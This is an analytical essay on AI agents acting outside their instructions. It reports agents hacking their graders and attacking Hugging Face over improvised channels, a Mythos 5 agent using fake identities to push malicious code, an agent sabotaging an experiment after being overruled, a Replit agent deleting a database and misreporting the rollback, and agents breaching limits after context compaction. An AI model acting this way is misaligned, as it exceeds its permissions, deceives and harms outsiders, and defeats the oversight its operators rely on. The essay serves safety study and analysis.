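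Pretraining loss also does not capture much of what makes agents useful. It hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while time horizons grew from minutes to hours. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about loss and publishes Anthropic's own curve.

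Loss has broken its earlier trend, but two broad indices of what finished models can do have not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In December METR suggested a tentative explanation, that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. For now, the loss data are good evidence that OpenAI has a much stronger base to build on, but not that its agents are improving seven times as fast.

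### Could a swarm of agents take over the internet?

The most specific warning comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thinks this could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Six to 12 months from publication is March to September 2027, so it is too early to know whether he is right.

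Amodei starts from an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. Agents clearly do sometimes attack targets nobody gave them, but Amodei's description of the group as a "fanatically devoted collective" is more open to question. Agents that try to hack their grader may be looking for a shortcut to a high score, a much narrower aim than seizing as many computers as possible.

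This matters for Amodei's next premise, that the damage stayed small because the agents lacked ability, not restraint. He says a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. But an agent that breaks into a server to find an answer has no obvious use for the server afterwards, so the damage may have been small because the agents' aim required little of it. To build a lasting botnet, they would need a reason to keep spreading and to resist removal. An open-ended task or a person who wanted the attack to succeed could give them that reason, but the incident is weak evidence that ordinary agents would build one unprompted.

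The premise that ability is growing fast has much better support. If agents' time horizons double every four months, they would become three to eight times as long in 6 to 12 months. That could make an attack far more effective. Still, the internet consists of billions of devices running many kinds of software, and their owners can disconnect or repair them. Most of these devices could not run a frontier model. The agents would therefore have to stay in their developer's data centre, where staff could switch them off, or steal the model and find other suitable computers. They could avoid this problem by releasing malicious software that spreads without them. "The entire internet" seems too strong, though a botnet could do enormous damage by controlling a small part of it.

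Finally, Amodei expects safeguards to fall behind. Defenders can use the same models, often before attackers get them, but people still have to fix the flaws the models find. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Each repair protects against every future attacker, human or AI, but a flaw stays open to attack until it is fixed, and Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now fixing flaws rather than finding them.

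Developers may also make agents less inclined to attack. Newer models have broken boundaries less often in tests, and if that improvement carries over to real use, a more capable swarm need not be similarly misaligned. It is hard to know whether it does, because a model that can recognise a test of its conduct may behave better in the test than elsewhere. METR's *Notes* describe work by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor on 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake.

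Together, the premises make it quite plausible that poorly supervised agents will carry out a damaging attack within Amodei's timeframe. They give much weaker support to the claim that such agents could keep control of most of the internet while people tried to take it back.

### Which kind of autonomy is close?

Longer time horizons are evidence about ability, and an agent that could complete half of all month-long software tasks might still stop when told to. Faster AI research would also increase ability, but it requires a company to let agents choose experiments, change its code and use its chips. Anthropic's agents already delegate hours of work to other agents. Such a company could lose control gradually, as its staff came to depend on the agents and approved research they no longer understood.

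Only Amodei's argument is mainly about independence, and his evidence is weakest on that point. The agents in the incident went where nobody had sent them, but to form a persistent botnet they would have to keep running while people tried to remove them.

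## What have AI agents already done outside their instructions?

During a test of hacking skill that OpenAI ran in July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was the largest of a series of incidents that AI companies and the UK government disclosed that summer. Agents being tested broke into real companies' computers, tried to deceive strangers and communicated through unapproved channels. Most of the accounts were written by the organisations that ran the tests, which had the best access to the evidence but also some reason to present it favourably.

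### How a hacking test reached Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used that way, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test, running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that was responsible for most of what followed. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. OpenAI wanted to see what the models could do, so it left out many of the safeguards in its released products.

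Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate through a shared internal system. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

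Agents stuck on impossible tasks tried to cheat, and within hours of setting up a message board they could produce the flag for any task. They kept going because the published description of ExploitGym led them to expect a second check, on whether an agent had used the intended flaw. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the flags the agents already had would have passed. Large groups of agents worked on ways to fool the expected check, and at the busiest point one agent was handing out about a tenth of the assignments. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, to gain information for the others. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

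OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. On the way, they had broken into an application that a customer was running at Modal, another cloud company. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster.

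Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert three days later, and staff connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July. They could have known much sooner, because in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July agents caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it didn't know how significant the earlier signs were. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. Agents had a new board running by 8 July. OpenAI has programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

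Some agents found the message board and declined to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. One paused because the plan involved unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had started, but most of the rest may never have come across it. More than half of the agents that did come across it joined the attack.

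METR's account has limits. It mostly covers a single week, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents to read much of them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though always on a small scale.

### An attack on a stranger's software project

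The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident later that month while running a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

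In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent then used another fake account to try to discredit him. It also edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

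AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It has found no lasting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

To measure the most the models could do, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and deliberately given the agents internet access, so this wasn't an escape from a sandbox. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models trained to behave well wouldn't need the instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge look impossible without breaking the rules. But Mythos 5 sometimes acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

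### What happened when AISI replayed the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5's written reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated character. If the model believed this, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by editing the summary that compaction leaves in an agent's memory (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

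They summarized the record of the run up to the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the agent was on the real internet. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access made up the responses to its actions.

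Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Yet with only about four additions, the model said more often than not, when researchers asked it directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had far more effect, but the model still carried out the attack in three of 25 samples.

Facts about who would be hurt made no measurable difference, but a plain prohibition made a large one. An operator therefore takes a considerable risk by relying on an agent to infer from context whom it should leave alone. Even the prohibition failed 12% of the time, so it isn't a safe substitute for a technical barrier, though it might work better in the main instructions, where real operators would usually put it.

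Mythos 5's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model frequently inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated and the attack could continue. They call this "motivated reasoning", and think the most likely motivation is completing the task. The model wasn't entirely wrong to suspect a simulation, since the replay was one, but that can't explain why the same model, given the same information, answered that a real person would be harmed.

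### The cases at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found four incidents in which a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, according to Digital Health Insights, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

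The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. This suggests breaches this serious are rare in Anthropic's internal work, although the result depends on one Claude model detecting what another had done.

Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, in which one of its models got past another company's digital security (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Associated Press). The model was Muse Spark, and its test environment was also misconfigured.

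### What the incidents have in common

That detail about Muse Spark comes from *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), which compares 22 incidents reported between January 2025 and September 2026. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, three in training or similar environments, and one in ordinary use.

| Question | Answers across the 22 incidents |
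|---|---|
| Could the agent complete its task legitimately? | No in 6, yes in 3, unknown in 9; the other 4 don't fit a simple yes or no |
| Did it stop safely? | It carried on in 13; 5 reports don't mention stopping; 4 are mixed |
| How many agents acted? | One in 14, several in 7, unknown in 1 |

The six incidents with impossible tasks include those at OpenAI and AISI and three of Anthropic's four. OpenAI's figures show how strong the connection can be. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates how much likelier an unsolved task was to come up than a solved one:

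$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

An agent that cannot finish its task also runs for longer and has more time to find the board, so the impossibility of the task may not explain all of this. Agents can also breach their instructions on tasks they could have done properly, as happened in three of the incidents.

Whether the agent can stop matters just as much. Bouke models a run as a series of attempts, each of which may end in success, a safe stop or a breach. If the task is impossible, success drops out. Let $e$ be the chance of a breach on each attempt and $g$ the chance of a safe stop. If both stay constant and nothing else ends the run, then

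$$P(\text{breach eventually}) = \frac{e}{e+g}$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of a breach and a 1% chance of stopping safely on each attempt, half of all runs end in a breach. Raising the chance of a safe stop to 9% cuts that to one in ten. If the agent has no chance of stopping, a breach is eventually certain, however unlikely it is on each attempt. Real chances probably change during a run, but this calculation shows why developers who reward agents for giving up on impossible tasks could prevent many breaches without making the agents less capable.

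Some agents did stop, or tried to. In a misconfigured test, Google's Gemini broke into three real systems and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. One of Anthropic's research models also called off its attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration kept the abort command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, but the harness kept it running. A safe stop therefore depends on the surrounding software as well as the model.

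Most incidents involved a single agent, so a break-in doesn't require many agents. In all seven incidents with several agents, the agents had improvised a shared channel that nobody intended them to have. At OpenAI, this let them combine discoveries that none had made alone. At AISI, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

These counts can't show how often agents try to cross a boundary, because people tend to write incident reports when something has gone wrong. Twenty of the 22 incidents had real effects outside the agent's permitted scope, and the reports don't record how many earlier attempts the environment had blocked.

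### Early loss of control, or badly run tests?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and Bouke reports that a United Nations scientific panel treated it as an early warning of loss of human control. On this reading, the important facts are that agents pursued aims nobody had given them, organised themselves, concealed some of what they did and went unnoticed for weeks. Amodei starts from the same facts in forecasting a botnet.

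In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls "rogue", the usual description of these agents, an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures important issues. Veiga notes a related objection, that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. On this view, the incidents are better evidence of careless testing than of machines slipping out of control.

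The second reading explains why nearly all the known cases come from tests. In 19 of Bouke's 22 incidents, agents had an open route to the internet. After its own incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that adding the instructions and harness from the released version of ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The second reading also fits the Anthropic cases fairly well. Testers have misled a model if they tell it that it is in a simulation and it then encounters a real company's server.

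Removing a filter is not an instruction to invent false identities, though, and careless testing can't explain why models differ so much under the same conditions. In AISI's simulated tests, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. METR found that the OpenAI agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside the scope of their tasks, so they weren't simply confused about where they were. At least one case arose outside hacking tests. Moody himself describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator, which Bouke lists as a training incident.

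The early-warning reading has gaps too, because it doesn't explain why the agents' aims stayed so narrow. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports that the agents tried to copy themselves elsewhere or keep running after the test. AISI's staff stopped all the runs within an hour of noticing the problem. These breaches don't meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of a loss of control, because people could regain control without extreme cost.

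The two readings conflict less than their supporters suggest. Bouke treats the chance of a breach as the chance that an agent attempts one, multiplied by the chance that its environment lets the attempt succeed, so a breach requires both. Anthropic accepts both factors in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), blaming poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Moody is right that "rogue" is a poor word for this, since it draws attention away from whoever set an impossible task, opened the connection and left the monitoring off. But better-run tests would have contained the agents without changing what they attempted.

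### Do newer models cross fewer boundaries?

AISI followed its replay with a larger experiment to test whether the attack was a one-off. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent had already failed several times at a hacking challenge, and recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. They also examined the reasoning of agents that didn't try.

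| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
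| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's rate fell sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's rose with each model. The last column matters because a model that held back only because the attack looked too difficult may go ahead if it becomes easier, and a more capable successor may go ahead when given the same task. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore much less reassuring than Opus 5.5's.

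Anthropic's own tests show a similar fall. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model, released in November, is less prone to leave its sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

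In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because the summer's incidents had made the company less confident overall.

Newer models increasingly recognise tests, which is a reason for caution. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of its conduct) in only 2% of AISI's scenarios. The later Anthropic models mentioned this much more often, and a model that suspects such a test generally doesn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall is due to better behaviour and how much to better detection of tests.

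GPT-6 Astra's 32% could instead be too high. In 89% of runs, its reasoning described the responses it was getting as fabricated, and a model that treats the whole environment as fake may attack more readily than it would on the real internet. AISI still counts these attacks as breaches because they went beyond the task, whether or not the target was real.

Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audits of its behaviour and judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The pseudonymous writer cheema quotes this result in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that 96% of the time in a separate UK government test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment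 test.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never crosses a boundary when it suspects a test, and suspects one in a share $q$ of scenarios. If its measured breach rate is 3.1%, its rate when it suspects nothing is

$$r = \frac{3.1\%}{1-q}$$

The rate is 5.4% if $q$ is 43%, still far below Mythos 5's 39%, and 78% if $q$ is 96%. Neither value of $q$ comes from the sandbox test. The lower rate is probably closer to the truth, because considering that something might be a test is a much weaker condition than acting differently as a result. cheema wants Anthropic to measure how suspicion changes its models' behaviour, which would replace this calculation's assumption with evidence.

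## Why might a small change turn a useful agent into a harmful one?

In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, a company that makes coding tools, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it.

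When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked when database queries came back empty, and that Replit's rollback function would not work. He recovered the data himself, and The Stack notes that Replit's guide described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent's explanation of why it acted may be no more reliable than its advice about the rollback.

Replit's agent had been useful because it could change databases, and it did harm by changing the wrong one at the wrong time. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback, and building a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, none of which required a better-behaved model.

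### How useful behaviour becomes harmful

One reason a small change might turn a useful agent into a harmful one is that the same ability can serve good and bad ends. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent with access to a bank account. The agent needs this access to buy things for its user, but could also use it to drain the account.

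*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate case in a simulated AI company. An agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to an experiment, and the project lead had overruled it. The agent noticed that the training program would load a saved file without checking it, a finding that would have been valuable in a code review. But the agent gave the program a file of zeros to load, which cancelled the experiment while the run still appeared to succeed.

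The persistence that makes an agent useful also makes it dangerous. Training rewards agents for finishing tasks, so they learn to look for another route when one fails. In one of the hacking tests that went wrong at Anthropic, the company's Mythos 5 model needed an email address to open an account on a public software site. It first tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register an address. When that failed, it found an email provider that the site had not blocked, opened the account and published malicious software. In an ordinary office job, finding such workarounds would count as resourcefulness. But an agent often encounters faults and prohibitions in the same form, as an error message or a refused request, so a habit of getting around faults can carry over to prohibitions.

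Instructions also tend to describe the goal more fully than the limits. Brookings notes that people are remarkably bad at defining what they want, and they are probably worse at listing everything they don't want. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a mailbox is unlikely to tell it not to resign from any committees. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents stated which computers the model was allowed to attack.

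An agent may stop following even an explicit limit as a conversation gets longer. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares rules that forbid something with rules that require something. One model, Mistral Large 3, followed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn but only 33% of the time at the sixteenth. It included a required incident number every time. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, never broke the ban, so this decline is avoidable.

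Finally, an agent can do a lot of damage before anybody reacts. If it deletes five messages a second and its owner needs two minutes to reach the off-switch, 600 messages will be gone. Summer Yue faced this problem with her mailbox. How much a delay matters depends on whether someone can undo the action. Lemkin's agent worked in seconds, but a rollback reduced the deletion to an inconvenience. A rollback cannot recall a confidential file that an agent has sent to a stranger.

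### What happens when an agent loses its limits

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested how these conditions combine. The researchers, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, built a simulated workplace in which every task was legitimate and the agent always had an acceptable way to finish, even if that meant reporting a problem and waiting. They varied three things:

- goal pressure, such as a deadline or a nearly full disk
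- lost constraints, where a summary replaced the agent's history and left out what it must not do
- an available unauthorised action, meaning a tool that would work but that the agent had no permission to use

In this study, "loss of control" means any unauthorised action that took effect, so attempts the system blocked did not count. This is much closer to a single breach than to the large-scale loss of control that worries Bengio and colleagues. The software recorded changes in the simulated workplace, so the result did not depend on the agent's own report.

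The main experiment tested five models in six domains under all eight combinations of the three factors, with five runs of each setup, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table combines the runs with and without goal pressure, so each row covers 300 runs.

| Constraints in the agent's memory | Unauthorised action available | Runs with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | No | 0% |
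| No | Yes | 55% |

The two zeros follow from the design, because an agent can't take an unauthorised action that doesn't exist. When such an action was available, losing the constraints made a breach about six times as likely, raising the rate from 9.3% to 55%. Goal pressure mattered much less. Among runs with lost constraints and an available action, it raised the rate from 49% to 61%, and for one of the five models the rate fell slightly.

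The researchers then tried ten more domains, including customer refunds, cloud repairs and account suspensions, with all three factors present. Agents breached their limits in 62% of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 30% for Tencent's own model, hy4-preview, to 92% for MiniMax M2.7. When the researchers repeated all 250 runs with the constraints restored and everything else the same, no agent breached its limits.

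A last comparison, in four of those domains, tested whether shortening the history was enough to cause breaches. Agents committed none in 100 runs when the shortened history kept the constraints, but committed breaches in 87% of runs when it omitted them. The researchers chose domains with high breach rates for this comparison, so 62% is a better estimate of the overall rate than 87%.

### The mailbox case

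One of the original six domains closely resembles what happened to Yue. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her instruction to the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until told to. In the experiment, the operator told the agent not to "alter, send, archive, or delete any message", to present a list, and to wait for confirmation.

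The agent began with those words in its memory. After a fixed number of steps, the software replaced its history with a summary that kept the objective and progress but left out the prohibition. The agent then gained access to a tool for deleting messages, and in the run that Ying and colleagues describe, it deleted three. Its status reports in such runs stayed confident and on-task, so a supervisor who read only those reports would have had no warning.

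Breaches occurred in 31 of the 200 mailbox runs, or 15.5%. The published totals imply that all 31 were among the 50 runs where the delete tool was available and the prohibition was missing, a rate of 62% for those runs. They also imply that no agent deleted anything in the 50 runs where the tool was available and the prohibition was still in memory. Even without the prohibition, the models differed widely. GLM-5.3 Flash deleted messages in one run out of ten, and MiniMax in all ten.

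The same totals show where the 9.3% came from. In a domain called artifact recovery, an agent must find a missing file using only its own organisation's resources, and report the task as blocked if the documented checks fail. This domain had 78 breaches. Only 50 of its runs combined lost constraints with an available unauthorised action, so at least 28 breaches must have happened while the constraints were in memory:

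$$78 - 50 = 28 = 9.33\% \times 300$$

Those were the only such breaches in the main experiment. Two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax, went outside their organisation in all ten of the runs where they could see the rule and had the opportunity. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in eight, and the other two models never did. Ying and colleagues don't discuss this concentration, but it suggests that a persistent agent can break a rule it can see when the permitted methods run out.

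This does not always happen. In one of the ten further domains, the agent must plan how to restore an earlier version of a live service. The permitted check fails there too, but no agent went ahead while the rule was in view. This may be because that rule named the forbidden action, while the rule about the missing file only described which resources the agent could use, so the agent had to work out what was forbidden.

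### How often would this happen outside the experiment?

The experiment was run in simulation, and the researchers removed the constraints on purpose, so it shows what agents do once a limit is gone but not how often limits disappear. It also included no models from Anthropic or Google. Even an agent with no breaches in 250 runs could have a true breach rate of about 1%, which would mean many breaches a day for a company that runs it thousands of times daily.

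In the live-service task, the operator asked for a plan, but the summary changed the objective to recovering the service and mentioned that a direct route was available, besides omitting the constraints. An agent that acted on that summary was arguably following the only instructions it had. Restoring the constraints was still enough to stop the agent, so the main finding holds, but a more neutral summary might have led to fewer breaches.

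An agent can also lose its limits without anyone deliberately removing them. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated Yue's situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The model deleted no email in 100 sessions before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had omitted the user's instruction.

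Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37%) and in two of the 25 where it was kept (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, still well above the zero that Ying and colleagues found.

Across a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. That figure probably overstates the problem for the best agents, because many of the tests placed a single instruction in a long record made from unrelated conversations, and most of the models that wrote the summaries were fairly small.

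Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents and found that summaries kept about 81% of the users' instructions. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about which features to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out a missing feature from the files it has already written, but a request not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

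Combining this with the Tencent result gives a rough idea of the danger. If a summary drops a prohibition 36.8% of the time, and an agent without it commits a breach 62% of the time, about 23% of runs would end in a breach. This estimate applies only to runs where compaction happens and a forbidden action is both available and useful, which is a small share of everyday work. The 62% also comes from runs with goal pressure and summaries that seemed to invite action. The true figure could easily be several times lower, but most businesses would need it to be far lower than that before accepting it for payments or customer records.

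### Does more autonomy always mean more risk?

Mitchell and colleagues think these dangers grow as people give up more control. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. Their scale divides this control into five levels. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it picks tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it controls whether the program runs another step. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

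Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products and research on agents and considered how autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, safety and truthfulness. Errors can accumulate as an agent takes more steps. Actions that are safe separately may be harmful together, and an agent with wide access can leak more if something goes wrong. An agent that writes its own code can also do things its guardrails don't cover, because their designers didn't anticipate them. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people should not develop fully autonomous agents, and that semi-autonomous ones offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

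They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Crews prepared for war until people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The example is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is less relevant to a mailbox, where a mistake does far less harm and a backup can undo most of it.

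The obvious objection is that benefits rise with autonomy too. Mitchell and colleagues accept this for five of their values, including efficiency and assistance to users. An agent that could guide a blind person through a busy staircase would be much less useful if it had to wait for approval at every step. Rising risk therefore can't settle how much autonomy is right. If $B_n$ is the benefit at level $n$ and $R_n$ the expected harm, moving up one level is worthwhile only when

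$$B_n - B_{n-1} > R_n - R_{n-1}$$

Suppose the owner of a mailbox agent spends two minutes a day approving its deletions. Letting the agent delete without approval saves that time. But if it then wrecks the mailbox on one day in a thousand, and rebuilding the mailbox takes 40 hours, the expected loss is 2.4 minutes a day, which is more than the change saves. With a backup that restores everything in an hour, the expected loss falls to under four seconds a day, and the change is clearly worth making. As in this invented example, the right level of autonomy can depend more on the backup than on the agent.

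Mitchell and colleagues say they find no clear benefit from full autonomy, but they do not attempt a calculation like this. Their review identifies kinds of benefit and harm without measuring either. Their paper therefore makes a more persuasive case that each extra degree of autonomy needs justification than that full autonomy is never justified.

The paper's definition of the highest level has also become harder to apply. Millions of people could now be said to use agents that write and run new code. But the fuller definition covers code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent that stays inside a secure sandbox. Whether a coding agent counts as fully autonomous then depends on whether its constraints hold, and people may not know that until something goes wrong.

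In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about a different kind of system. They define a fully autonomous AI as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They acknowledge that autonomous AI has many benefits and answer six counterarguments to their position. Replit's agent was not fully autonomous by their definition, because Lemkin had set its task and was supervising it. Much of the harm so far has come from agents that are much less autonomous than those they would ban.

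### How thin is the line?

The Tencent result makes the line between a useful agent and a harmful one look very thin. Removing a few sentences made an agent that had never breached its limits breach them most of the time. The problem also looks easy to fix, because restoring the sentences ended the breaches. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports much the same result across seven models and nine tasks. No agent broke a rule while it was in view, but 30% did after compaction. Copying the rule back in after every compaction returned the rate to zero and took only about 47 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

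This works only if the agent would have obeyed the rule had it been there. An agent may cross a limit because it doesn't know about it, which is a failure of information, or despite knowing about it, which is a failure of disposition, or how it tends to act. One way to distinguish them is to tell the agent about the limit and see whether its behaviour changes.

| Test | Breaches with the limit missing or after compaction | Breaches with the limit in view |
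|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, ten further domains | 62% | 0% |
| Ying and colleagues, missing file | 100% | 56% |
| Wang and colleagues, mailbox | 30% | 13% |
| Chen, nine tasks | 30% | 0% |

The drop from the middle column to the last is roughly the share of breaches that a lack of information can explain. The breaches that remain in the last column seem to come more from the agents' dispositions, although some of those agents may have misread the rule. By this measure, most breaches in these tests happened because the agents lacked information. But the tests mostly involved office tasks with an easy, honest alternative, such as asking the owner.

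In harder cases, clearer information did not always stop the model. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the UK AI Security Institute's replay of a different attack, even an explicit prohibition sometimes failed to stop the attack.

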